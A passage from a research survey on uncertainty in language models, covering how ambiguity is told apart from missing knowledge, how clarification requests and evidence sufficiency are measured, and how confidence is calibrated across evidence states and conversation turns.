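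Take the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, an example from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose a model is certain of both answers and the two clarifications are equally likely. Half of the pooled answers are Holloway and half are Johansson, so the total entropy is

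$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Within each clarification the entropy is 0, so the whole bit is disagreement. The system should ask which film the user means.

Now suppose the question names the 1967 film, and the model is evenly split between Holloway and another actor. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit. But clarifications can only restate this question, so the model is evenly split on every version. The average uncertainty within the clarifications is 1 bit, and the disagreement between them is 0. The system should look up the cast, because the user has nothing to add.

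The two problems can occur together. A model that is sure of the answer for the 2016 film but evenly split between two actors for the 1967 film has 1.5 bits of total uncertainty, with 1 bit from disagreement between the clarifications and 0.5 bits from uncertainty within them. The system should ask which film the user means and, if it is the 1967 one, look up the cast.

Explicit clarifications also help detect ambiguity when a model assumes one reading without saying so. If the model always assumes the 2016 film, it answers "Scarlett Johansson" every time, so its answers to the original question have an entropy of 0. When a clarification names the 1967 film, the model answers "Holloway" instead, and the pooled answers to the clarified versions have an entropy of 1 bit. The formula captures this disagreement because it splits the entropy of the pooled answers, not of the answers to the original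 question.

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the disagreement term separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717. The entropy of the ordinary answers scored 0.549, and asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous scored 0.550. On a second set, whose instructions had more obvious ambiguities, the method scored 0.813.

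The score on those questions rose to 0.898 with the clarifications that came with AmbigQA. Much of the method's error therefore seems to come from generated clarifications that miss the relevant interpretation. If the clarifying model doesn't produce a clarification that mentions the 1967 film, the answering model looks as certain as before. Some of AmbigQA's ambiguities are hard to find, since people noticed many of them only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

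A model may also keep answering according to its default reading after a clarification rules that reading out. When Baan and colleagues gave Gemini the questions that specified one reading, 68.7% of its answers were right for that reading, but 74.2% were right for at least one reading of the original question. Some of the difference probably comes from answers to readings the clarification had excluded.

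The two terms also measure ambiguity and ignorance imperfectly. Average disagreement was 0.67 for ambiguous questions but still 0.28 for clear ones, perhaps because a model that guesses will give different answers to different versions of a question by chance. Uncertainty within the clarifications can include randomness from sampling, which *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* treats as a third component alongside input ambiguity and knowledge gaps. If a model repeats the same false answer under a clarification, its uncertainty there is 0 even though it doesn't know the answer.

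Even a rough estimate of ambiguity can help predict errors, however. Staliūnaitė and colleagues train one error predictor, $E_u$, for clear questions and another, $E_a$, for ambiguous ones. They then combine the two using the estimated probability $\hat{a}$ that a question is ambiguous:

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u + \hat{a}\,E_a$$

Information about ambiguity lets the predictor give more weight to uncertainty scores on clear questions, where they are more informative. Using it raised the prediction rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some scores.

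### Editing the request without interpreting it

A language model has to interpret a request before it can rewrite it, so the rewriting may remove the ambiguity that a detector is meant to find. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, avoid this by using edits that require no understanding of the question. Some replace a word with a dictionary synonym. Others change "Who's" to "Who is" or "Who" to "Which person", or put "Hey so" in front of the question. The detector pools the answers to the original and edited versions and measures how much they disagree in meaning. Another version of the detector, which requires access to the model's internals, edits only the words that most affect the answer.

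The researchers tested three model families on two sets of written questions and two sets about images. Averaged over the four sets, their detectors had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.64, while the best earlier method for each family had 0.57 to 0.59. Individual results ranged from 0.790 on questions about images to 0.501 on AmbigQA questions that came with a Wikipedia passage. The researchers suggest that a long passage leads the model to settle on one reading regardless of how they edit the question.

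Their concern about rewriting also had some support. On one of the image sets, when a language model paraphrased the questions instead, AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.637 and the measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions was lower than with no edits at all. This doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues' results, because a paraphrase that settles on one reading hides the others, while clarification ensembling prompts for different readings and loses information only if it misses some. The two papers used different models and tests, so their scores don't show which method is better.

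Small edits don't always reveal that a question is ambiguous. Using Gemma 3 27B's answers to 720 image questions, the detector found 376 of the 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of the 180 clear ones. Of the 164 it missed, 154 had an unclear reference, such as a "that" which could refer to several objects. The model sometimes chose one object and kept to it through all the edits, though an explicit clarification might have made it switch.

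Of the 46 false alarms, 22 were on counting questions, where the model's answers probably varied because it couldn't count the objects reliably. A single disagreement score can't separate this lack of ability from an unclear request. When Chen and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B its answers to the edited questions and let it answer again, accuracy on AmbigQA rose by 14 points for ambiguous questions and 18 points for clear ones. The edits seem to reveal unstable answers in general at least as well as they reveal ambiguity.

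### Readings the model doesn't know

The readings a model can consider depend on what it knows. Someone who has never heard of the 1967 *Jungle Book* can't suspect that the question is ambiguous between the two films. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, which depends on the set $\mathcal{W}(x)$ of all valid answers to a question $x$, from model ambiguity, which depends on $\mathcal{M}(x)$, the subset that a particular model can supply. For a model that knows only the 2016 film, $\mathcal{W}(x)$ has two members but $\mathcal{M}(x)$ has one. They propose that a model decline if $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is empty, answer if it has one member, and ask for clarification if it has more.

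CircleClar estimates $\mathcal{M}(x)$ by checking whether the model can recover each candidate answer from a clarified question. The model first lists all plausible answers, six times. For each candidate, it writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, then answers the new question ten times. For example, CircleClar keeps "Sterling Holloway" if the clarified question about the 1967 film produces his name at least 60% of the time. An answer that the model made up is less likely to pass this check.

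Tang and colleagues scored the estimated sets by F1, which combines precision (the share of proposed answers that belong in the set) with recall (the share of the set that the method finds). On 100 questions they had checked by hand, CircleClar scored 74.1% with GPT-5.4-mini, and a version of clarification ensembling adapted to the task scored 63.9%. With the stronger GPT-5.5, clarification ensembling did better, scoring 77.9% to CircleClar's 68.9%. The return trip mainly removes bad candidates, which stronger models propose less often, and it can't add a reading that the model left off its lists.

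CircleClar was also the best method in most settings for deciding whether to answer, ask or decline. Most earlier ambiguity detectors were close to chance when the correct label depended on the model. The comparison somewhat favours CircleClar, though, because the researchers used the same kind of recovery test to decide which answers each model could supply.

They checked the 100 questions by hand because AmbigQA's labels are unreliable. For example, the question of who landed the first quadruple jump in figure skating is labeled ambiguous because annotators added a version about the first woman to do so. Such errors affect all results on AmbigQA, including those of Hou, Staliūnaitė, Baan and their colleagues, and may make detectors look worse than they are.

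The rule for choosing a response has a more serious problem. Under this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson", even though the user may have meant the older film. If they did, missing knowledge and the unclear request would together cause a confident error. The same can happen with a model that has heard of both films but knows only one cast, because $\mathcal{M}(x)$ leaves out readings that the model can recognise but not answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In both cases, the model could at least name the film its answer refers to.

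Missing knowledge can also lead a model to invent interpretations of a question. Baan and colleagues showed models ten of their own answers to a question and let them choose whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. When the ten answers named different actors for one film role, a model sometimes explained the difference by inventing other adaptations of the film, then asked the user which one they meant.

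The models' choices to answer, clarify or decline reflected their uncertainty. Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers were right for 57% of the questions it chose to answer, 13% of those it chose to clarify and 9% of those it declined. But it was much worse at identifying whether the uncertainty came from an ambiguous question or missing knowledge. Of the questions it chose to clarify, 57% were ambiguous, compared with 55% of those it answered and 51% of those it declined. Gemini did somewhat better, with 64%, 54% and 45% respectively.

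### When any of several answers will do

Some questions, such as a request to name one of the two winners of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, need neither a clarification nor a search, but a model that knows both winners can still look unsure. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* studies this problem with MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions that each have one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy increased from 48.0% to 61.7%, while the agreement among its answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, agreement fell by only 6 percentage points.

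The proposed remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation, adds up the probabilities of the likely answers instead of looking for a single winner. It samples several responses $s$, sorts them into groups $C_m$ with the same meaning, and computes

$$P(C_m) = \sum_{s \in C_m} p(s), \qquad \text{confidence} = \sum_{m:\,P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability the model gives to the response and $\tau$ is a cutoff that removes unlikely groups. If a model gives two laureates 45% each, its confidence is 90% instead of 45%. If it is guessing among dozens of names at 1% each, a handful of samples adds up to only a few percent.

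On single-answer questions, the method's AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.805 without a cutoff, about the same as the best existing methods. On the full mix of questions it was 0.767, compared with 0.753 for the second-best method, agreement among answers. The improvement is small but takes little work, because the method performs just as well without the grouping and the cutoff. It does need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The total must also stay as it is, because rescaling the probabilities to add up to one would give every question the same confidence and an AUROC of 0.5. The researchers evaluated the method by AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

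Semantic Confidence Aggregation also gives the same 90% confidence whether a model assigns 45% each to two valid answers or to two competing guesses at a single-answer question. In the second case, the model will be wrong at least half the time. The method works to the extent that models give high probabilities mostly to correct answers. It is unsuitable for ambiguous requests, since "Holloway" and "Johansson" together would produce high confidence even though the user wants only one of them. It is best for questions whose wording makes clear that any valid answer will do.

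### Separate ratings for the action and the request

Many of these methods require dozens of answers to each question. An agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, would have to repeat this process at every step, which would take a lot of computation. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) proposes a method that needs only one response per step.

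At each step $t$, the model reads the goal, its latest observation and the history of the task. It writes out its reasoning and then rates the request uncertainty $u_t$, with an explanation. A rating of 0 means that the goal specifies everything, 0.5 means that it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. Only then does the model propose an action $a_t$ and state its confidence $c_t$ that the action will help complete the task. The agent's actual action is

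$$a_t^{\star} = \begin{cases} \text{ask for clarification} & \text{if } u_t \ge \theta \\ a_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\theta$ is normally 0.5. The agent adds both ratings and their explanations to the history, so it can refer to them in later steps. With a single confidence score, a hard task and a vague request can look the same.

Matsnev tested this in two simulated environments, each with about half of its tasks deliberately underspecified. In WebShop, where the agent shops online, the incomplete instructions lacked details such as colour or material. In ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores, the incomplete goals lacked either the object or the place, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full goal and continued.

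The comparison included two methods that use a single confidence score and let the agent ask for clarification. One discards the score after each step, and the other keeps it in the history. F1 here combines the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked.

| Model | ALFWorld F1: score discarded / score kept / two ratings | WebShop F1: score discarded / score kept / two ratings |
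|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.367 / 0.538 / 0.638 | 0.125 / 0.143 / 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.771 / 0.767 / 0.722 | 0.116 / 0.176 / 0.614 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.087 / 0.383 / 0.667 | 0.405 / 0.355 / 0.756 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.433 / 0.568 / 0.639 | 0.074 / 0.168 / 0.505 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.299 / 0.241 / 0.722 | 0.165 / 0.220 / 0.250 |
| Average | 0.391 / 0.499 / 0.678 | 0.177 / 0.212 / 0.455 |

On ALFWorld, the two ratings improved average F1 by 73% over the method that discards the score and by 36% over the one that keeps it. The exception was DeepSeek, which asked about too many complete tasks. Its success rate also fell, from 54% with the method that discards the score to 23% with the two ratings. On WebShop, the two ratings gave the highest F1 for every model, but GPT-5.1 barely improved and asked about only a tenth of the incomplete tasks.

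These gains look less impressive next to the score of an agent that always asks for clarification. When half the tasks are incomplete, such an agent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The new method's average F1 is only slightly higher than that on ALFWorld and well below it on WebShop. Accuracy is more informative, because always asking would be right only about half the time. The two ratings averaged 68% accuracy on ALFWorld but 49% on WebShop, no better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse than chance on WebShop, where it asked for clarification on about a quarter of the incomplete tasks and more than three-quarters of the complete ones.

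No single threshold suited every model. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 on ALFWorld from 0.722 to 0.878 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.638 to 0.071. A model's reported request uncertainty therefore needs recalibration too, and a developer would have to use labelled tasks to choose a threshold for each model.

The extra rating may also take reasoning away from the task. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with the discarded score, 27.8% with the kept score and 27.0% with two ratings. In some of the tasks where only the new method failed, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the goal was complete and little on what to do.

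Action confidence predicted failure about as well as the single scores did, so separating the two ratings did little harm there. But GPT-5.1 was overconfident with all three methods on every benchmark, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66. Some of the best results for predicting failure also depended little on the model's confidence. On ALFWorld, a score based on the product of every step's confidence had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1. When Matsnev replaced the confidences with random numbers, the AUROCs were still 0.92 to 0.94, because failed attempts took more steps and longer attempts tended to get lower scores.

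## Can a model learn how much evidence it needs before answering?

After a model searches for documents or asks the user for a missing detail, it has to decide again whether to answer or keep looking. The amount of material it has gathered is a poor guide, because one document may be enough to answer the question when ten others on the same subject are not.

### Right answers from insufficient text

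Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when the added text isn't enough. They count a text as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite and plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can check for sufficiency without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy on 115 examples that people had labelled.

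The models of that time declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that decrease was desirable, since the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents didn't contain enough information.

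The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues think this was mostly because the models already knew the answers from training. Other questions were easy to guess, such as those with a yes-or-no answer. In some cases, the model combined the text with what it already knew. One question asked which television role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played. The text listed the film's actresses but not their other roles, so the model had to know the role from training.

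A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from both the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. On one set of questions, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of them, adding the label raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 5% over using confidence alone. The label did not improve results for Gemma 27B on a harder set.

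*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which studies partly covered questions, notes that these labels are binary. They are also the same for every model, although a text missing one fact in a chain may be enough for a model that already knows that fact but not for one that doesn't.

### Confidence that changes with the evidence

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) measures whether evidence is sufficient by whether the model succeeds. An evidence state $x$ is a question plus the facts shown, and $p^*(x)$ is the chance that a particular model answers correctly given $x$. The model must state its confidence $c(x)$ before it answers, and this confidence should meet two criteria. The first is ordinary calibration across all evidence states.

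The second is sensitivity to evidence. If $x_s$ and $x_t$ are two evidence states of the same question, confidence should differ between them by as much as the chance of success does:

$$c(x_t) - c(x_s) \approx p^*(x_t) - p^*(x_s)$$

Together these make up evidence-state calibration. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time without a key document and 90% of the time with it. If it reports 50% confidence in both cases, it is perfectly calibrated over the two, but its confidence doesn't help decide whether to look for the document. The flat model has the same problem, but here it occurs within a single question.

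Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of any confidence splits into a part between questions and a part within them:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - p^*)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[(\bar{c}_i - \bar{p}^*_i)^2\bigr]}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2m_i^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2\Bigr]}_{\text{within questions}}$$

Here $\bar{c}_i$ and $\bar{p}^*_i$ are the average confidence and average chance of success over the $m_i$ evidence states of question $i$. The term $\delta_{st}$ is the change in confidence from state $s$ to state $t$ minus the change in the chance of success.

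In the example, average confidence and average success are both 50%, so the error between questions is 0. From one state to the other, success changes by 0.8 but confidence stays the same, so $\delta_{st}$ is −0.8 in one direction and 0.8 in the other. The error within the question is (0.64 + 0.64)/8 = 0.16. If the model instead reported 20% without the document and 100% with it, its confidence would change by the right amount but be 10 points too high in both states. The error would then be 0.01 between questions and 0 within them.

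### Training on ten answers per evidence state

Li and colleagues propose SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), which trains a model to predict its chance of answering correctly in each evidence state. They build several states for every question and sample ten answers from the model in each one. If seven are right, the target $\hat{p}(x)$ for that state is 0.7.

A copy of the model then learns to predict these targets. The prompt asks whether the available information is sufficient to answer correctly and allows two replies, A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". The copy doesn't write out a reply. The researchers read the scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_S$ that it gives the two letters and turn them into a confidence:

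$$c(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_S}}$$

Training adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\hat{p}(x)\log c(x) - \bigl(1-\hat{p}(x)\bigr)\log\bigl(1-c(x)\bigr)$$

With a target of 0.7, the loss is 0.61 at a confidence of 70% and 0.93 at 95%. This loss is the logarithmic score from Rewarding Doubt with its sign reversed. Here too, training affects only the confidence, because the answers come from the unchanged original model. Ten samples give only a rough target, but the errors average out over many states, so the confidence with the lowest expected loss is still the true chance of success.

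Kadavath and colleagues also used sampled answers to train P(IK), but their training questions had no supporting documents, which they added only in testing. SuffiCE is trained on the same question many times with different facts, so it can learn which facts affect whether an answer will be correct.

### Results on diagnoses and linked facts

Li and colleagues used three datasets. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. MedQA contains cases based on the US medical licensing exam, and the model names the diagnosis itself. In both, every evidence state includes the patient's history, and some add the physical examination, imaging or other tests. MuSiQue questions require three linked facts, each from a different paragraph.

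For MuSiQue, the states ranged from the question alone to the question with all three supporting paragraphs. The researchers replaced any missing supporting paragraphs with related but unhelpful ones, so every state except the question alone had three paragraphs. The model therefore couldn't tell from length whether it had enough evidence.

They compared SuffiCE with three baselines: the same A-or-S signal before training, a stated probability, and Platt scaling of the untrained signal, which adjusts confidence without changing the order of the answers. The table gives Brier scores.

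| Model | MIMIC: untrained / Platt / SuffiCE | MedQA: untrained / Platt / SuffiCE | MuSiQue: untrained / Platt / SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143 / 0.097 / 0.085 | 0.132 / 0.108 / 0.103 | 0.122 / 0.097 / 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 / 0.110 / 0.098 | 0.268 / 0.134 / 0.107 | 0.197 / 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127 / 0.099 / 0.080 | 0.143 / 0.126 / 0.091 | 0.182 / 0.123 / 0.092 |
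| Kimi K2.6 | 0.219 / 0.124 / 0.105 | 0.223 / 0.150 / 0.141 | 0.184 / 0.142 / 0.134 |

SuffiCE had the best score in all twelve cases, 20% to 60% lower than the untrained signal and 5% to 28% lower than Platt scaling. Much of the improvement over the untrained signal came from correcting its level. For Kimi K2.6, Platt scaling alone achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement on every dataset. But Platt scaling can't improve AUROC, which SuffiCE raised from 0.686 to 0.844 for Kimi on MIMIC. Its smallest AUROC gain was for Qwen3.5-4B on MedQA, from 0.763 to 0.773.

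SuffiCE's average score was about 0.1 on each dataset, which is worse than it looks. The scores compare confidence with the success rate over ten answers, not with a single right or wrong answer, so a perfect estimator would score below 0.01. The square root of 0.1 is 0.32, so the typical error for a single evidence state was about 30 percentage points.

A more practical test is to let the model answer only a fixed share of cases, the ones in which it is most confident. This table gives the accuracy of those answers.

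| Share answered | MIMIC: untrained / stated / SuffiCE | MedQA: untrained / stated / SuffiCE | MuSiQue: untrained / stated / SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.2% / 95.3% / 100.0% | 93.7% / 74.3% / 99.1% | 55.2% / 52.5% / 68.9% |
| 30% | 93.4% / 95.3% / 98.5% | 77.8% / 73.4% / 84.2% | 45.3% / 47.7% / 56.2% |
| 50% | 89.9% / 92.4% / 95.5% | 65.4% / 63.3% / 74.0% | 39.4% / 34.7% / 42.6% |

SuffiCE was better at every share. On the two medical sets, the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence were almost all right, but on MuSiQue nearly a third of that tenth were wrong.

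### Two paragraphs out of three

The effect of the training can be seen on MuSiQue's chain questions, such as one about who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, the second identifies the convert as Ali, and the third names the man Ali appointed, Abu Musa Ashaari. Someone with only the first two paragraphs has made progress but still can't answer the question.

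The untrained signal rose with every useful paragraph. On the test set's chain questions, it averaged 0.71 when the model had the first two paragraphs, even though the model answered only 6% of them correctly at that point. SuffiCE averaged 0.16, which is still too high but low enough for the model to keep looking. SuffiCE's confidence and the success rate both rose once the model had the third paragraph.

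The researchers also varied which two of the three paragraphs they showed, keeping the amount of evidence fixed. Success was high only when the pair included the third paragraph, even though one link was still missing. The untrained signal was about the same for every pair, while SuffiCE was low for the pair made up of the first two paragraphs and higher for the pairs that included the third.

Even complete evidence may not be enough for some models. Another question was when the people who first brought slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. With all three paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly in only three of ten attempts. The untrained signal was 0.96 and SuffiCE was 0.34. The text was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, but this model usually failed to combine the facts.

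SuffiCE did less well in a MedQA case about a newborn with a blocked bowel, where it was too confident until a biopsy confirmed the diagnosis. With the history alone, Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in two of ten attempts, but SuffiCE gave 0.50. With an X-ray added, the model was right in four of ten attempts and SuffiCE gave 0.51. After the biopsy, the model was right in all ten and SuffiCE rose to 0.97. The untrained signal was at least 0.96 throughout.

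Across all pairs of states, confidence still changed by the wrong amount. For Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, the average gap between the change in confidence and the change in success was 24 percentage points, down from 38.

### New models and new datasets

To test whether the varied evidence mattered, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on complete evidence only, for the same number of training steps. Its Brier scores were 0.130 on MIMIC, 0.131 on MedQA and 0.101 on MuSiQue, compared with 0.098, 0.107 and 0.078 for the full method. Training on complete evidence was about as good as Platt scaling on two datasets and, on MIMIC, slightly worse than no training. This supports the idea behind SuffiCE, but the restricted version was trained on one state per question instead of four to eight, so part of the difference may come from having fewer distinct examples.

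The estimator can be a different model from the one that answers. When the team trained Qwen models to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates, the 27-billion-parameter model matched or beat the Brier score of Kimi's own trained copy on every dataset. The 4-billion-parameter model did much worse. A developer could therefore train a separate estimator for a commercial model using only that model's answers to sampled questions. The result also suggests that SuffiCE depends little on access to the answering model's internal state. SuffiCE resembles the outside observer in Yax and colleagues' account, who learns from experience which questions a model gets wrong.

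That kind of learning should transfer poorly to unfamiliar questions. SuffiCE's level of confidence did transfer poorly when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on one medical dataset and tested it on the other.

| Training → test | AUROC: untrained / transferred / trained on the test dataset | Brier score: untrained / transferred / trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC → MedQA | 0.746 / 0.779 / 0.815 | 0.268 / 0.189 / 0.107 |
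| MedQA → MIMIC | 0.689 / 0.746 / 0.819 | 0.124 / 0.167 / 0.098 |

Ranking improved in both directions, so some of what the model had learned about decisive evidence carried over. But training on MedQA made the Brier score on MIMIC worse than with no training. The model answered correctly in 50% of the MedQA states and 81% of the MIMIC states, and after transfer its confidence stayed near the level of the dataset it was trained on. Platt scaling on some labelled cases from the new hospital or subject might correct this, since the ranking is already better, but a developer without such cases wouldn't know that the confidence was too low.

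The experiments were also small, with test sets of 60 admissions, 63 cases and 80 questions, and the models answered without written reasoning. More importantly, the researchers prepared all the evidence in advance. In a live conversation, the facts a model has depend on what it asks for, and a model that asks poor questions could end up with a set of evidence unlike any in its training.

### Confidence over several turns

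Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, came closer to a conversation by giving models one clue at a time. In one game, the model has to name a secret city from facts such as its continent and climate. Many cities fit the first clue, so confidence should start low and rise. The clues were fixed in advance here too, but the model guessed after each one, which let the researchers compare confidence with accuracy at every stage. They also counted how often confidence was higher at a later turn than at an earlier one, using Kendall's $\tau$:

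$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of turns with a rise} - \text{pairs with a fall}}{\text{all pairs of turns}}$$

A value of 1 means that confidence rose at every turn, and 0 means that there was no trend.

They proposed a signal called P(Sufficient). Unlike P(True), which measures confidence only in the answer, P(Sufficient) is the probability the model gives to the clues ruling out every other answer, so it can stay low even after a lucky guess. For Llama 3.1 70B on the city game, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 80 percentage points with P(True), 66 with stated confidence and 5 with P(Sufficient). Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.03 for P(True) and 0.82 for P(Sufficient).

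However, the new signal was not reliably better. For Qwen2.5-72B on a version of twenty questions, its gap was 46 points, compared with 42 for P(True). The gaps also compare only the averages at each stage, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they do for the flat model.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether confidence responded to information or only to the length of the conversation by replacing some clues with an empty exchange, in which the model learned only that a hint was valid. P(True) for Qwen2.5-72B on the city game rose from 52% to 67% after the empty exchange and to 81% after a real clue, so about half of the increase occurred without new information. For Llama 70B, P(Sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue. The researchers count the fall as a strength, but by Li and colleagues' second criterion, confidence shouldn't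 have changed because the evidence hadn't. For Qwen2.5-72B, P(Sufficient) fell from 65% to 52% after a real clue, about as much as after an empty exchange.

The form of the evidence also mattered. Putting the same clues into a single summary barely changed accuracy, but it lowered P(Sufficient) for Qwen2.5-7B on twenty questions from 63% to 13%. A threshold chosen for conversations could therefore fail on summaries of those conversations.

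Users can also pressure a model without giving it new information. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, a different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), asked a question and then tried to persuade the model to change its answer. On trivia, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's token probability rose from 6% to 26% at the second turn. Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Across three question sets, the model had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose.

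The team trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's activations at each turn. It reduced the second-turn ECE on trivia to 2%, but lowered the overall Brier score only from 0.222 to 0.200. The training target is a likely reason for the small improvement in Brier score. The network learned to predict the average accuracy of answers with similar token probabilities at the same turn, which corrects the level of confidence but does little to train it to separate right answers from wrong ones within such a group.

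### Would the missing input change the answer?

Researchers can ask a model to predict the effect of evidence it hasn't seen, instead of asking for a probability. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, did this with ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model did a task with only one of two inputs, such as naming a film's genres from its plot summary without its poster. It also predicted the answer it would give with both inputs and stated whether the one it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing input and checked the predictions.

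| Task and inputs | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary or poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a mathematical function, from text or a graph | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text or a picture | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from half of a car's camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

These are medians over the ten models and both choices of missing input. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and never changed in the other two.

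For the mathematical tasks, the predictions were reasonable in principle because the text and the picture contain the same information, but the models went wrong because they didn't read the two equally well. As with the *Lord of the Rings* question, a prompt can contain all the necessary information and still not be enough for a particular model.

The models rarely called their input insufficient. On the film task, they did so at a median rate of 11.6%, and these claims identified only 13.9% of the cases where the answer later changed. When a model made such a claim, its answer changed 77.6% of the time. Javadov and colleagues describe this as high precision, but about 70% of all answers changed, so claims made at random would have been nearly as precise. The driving questions are better evidence that the claims were informative, because the claims there had a median precision of 100% and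 identified 58.6% of the changes.

Some of the gap depends on the prompt, which told the model to repeat its answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this instruction for two models, the predicted rate of change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate. A film's answer also counted as changed if a single genre differed, but a looser rule lowered the actual rate only to 62.9%. The main results come from models answering without extended reasoning. The study compares the model's answers with each other and not with the truth, so a change is not necessarily an improvement.

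### When to stop looking

A model that detects missing information may still misjudge how much is missing. Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with missing facts and asked how many more facts were needed. The models labelled fewer than 1% of these problems complete, but they underestimated the number of missing facts and had trouble identifying them. A model like this would ask a sensible first question and then answer before it had enough facts.

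Stopping a search too soon seems to reduce accuracy more than stopping too late. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined models that search repeatedly while answering scientific questions. Accuracy averaged 61.5% when they stopped before finding enough evidence and 74.2% when they stopped at the right time. Searching longer than necessary wasted effort but didn't reduce accuracy significantly.

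Models may also fail to act on a correct judgment. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rated their own search results and often kept using a search tool after judging its results useless. Stating the stopping rule or the cost of a search in the prompt was not enough to fix this.

How much evidence is worth gathering depends on its price as well as on the model's confidence. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, let models answer a multiple-choice question themselves or take an expert's answer for a fee. A correct answer earned 1 point. If the model's own chance of being right is $c$, the expert's is $a$ and the fee is $k$, the model should ask only when

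$$a - k > c$$

With a 60% chance of its own and a 90% expert, it should ask at a fee of 0.1 points but not at 0.4.

The seven open-weight models in the main experiment asked the expert more often when their confidence was lower, but they largely ignored the expert's accuracy and the fee. With no fee, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a 4-point decrease to a 6-point increase. At the highest fee, a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model, yet the models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. Part of the problem was arithmetic. The models picked the better action only 59% to 69% of the time when given the accuracies and fees as plain numbers, compared with 83% to nearly 100% when the prompt gave both expected scores.

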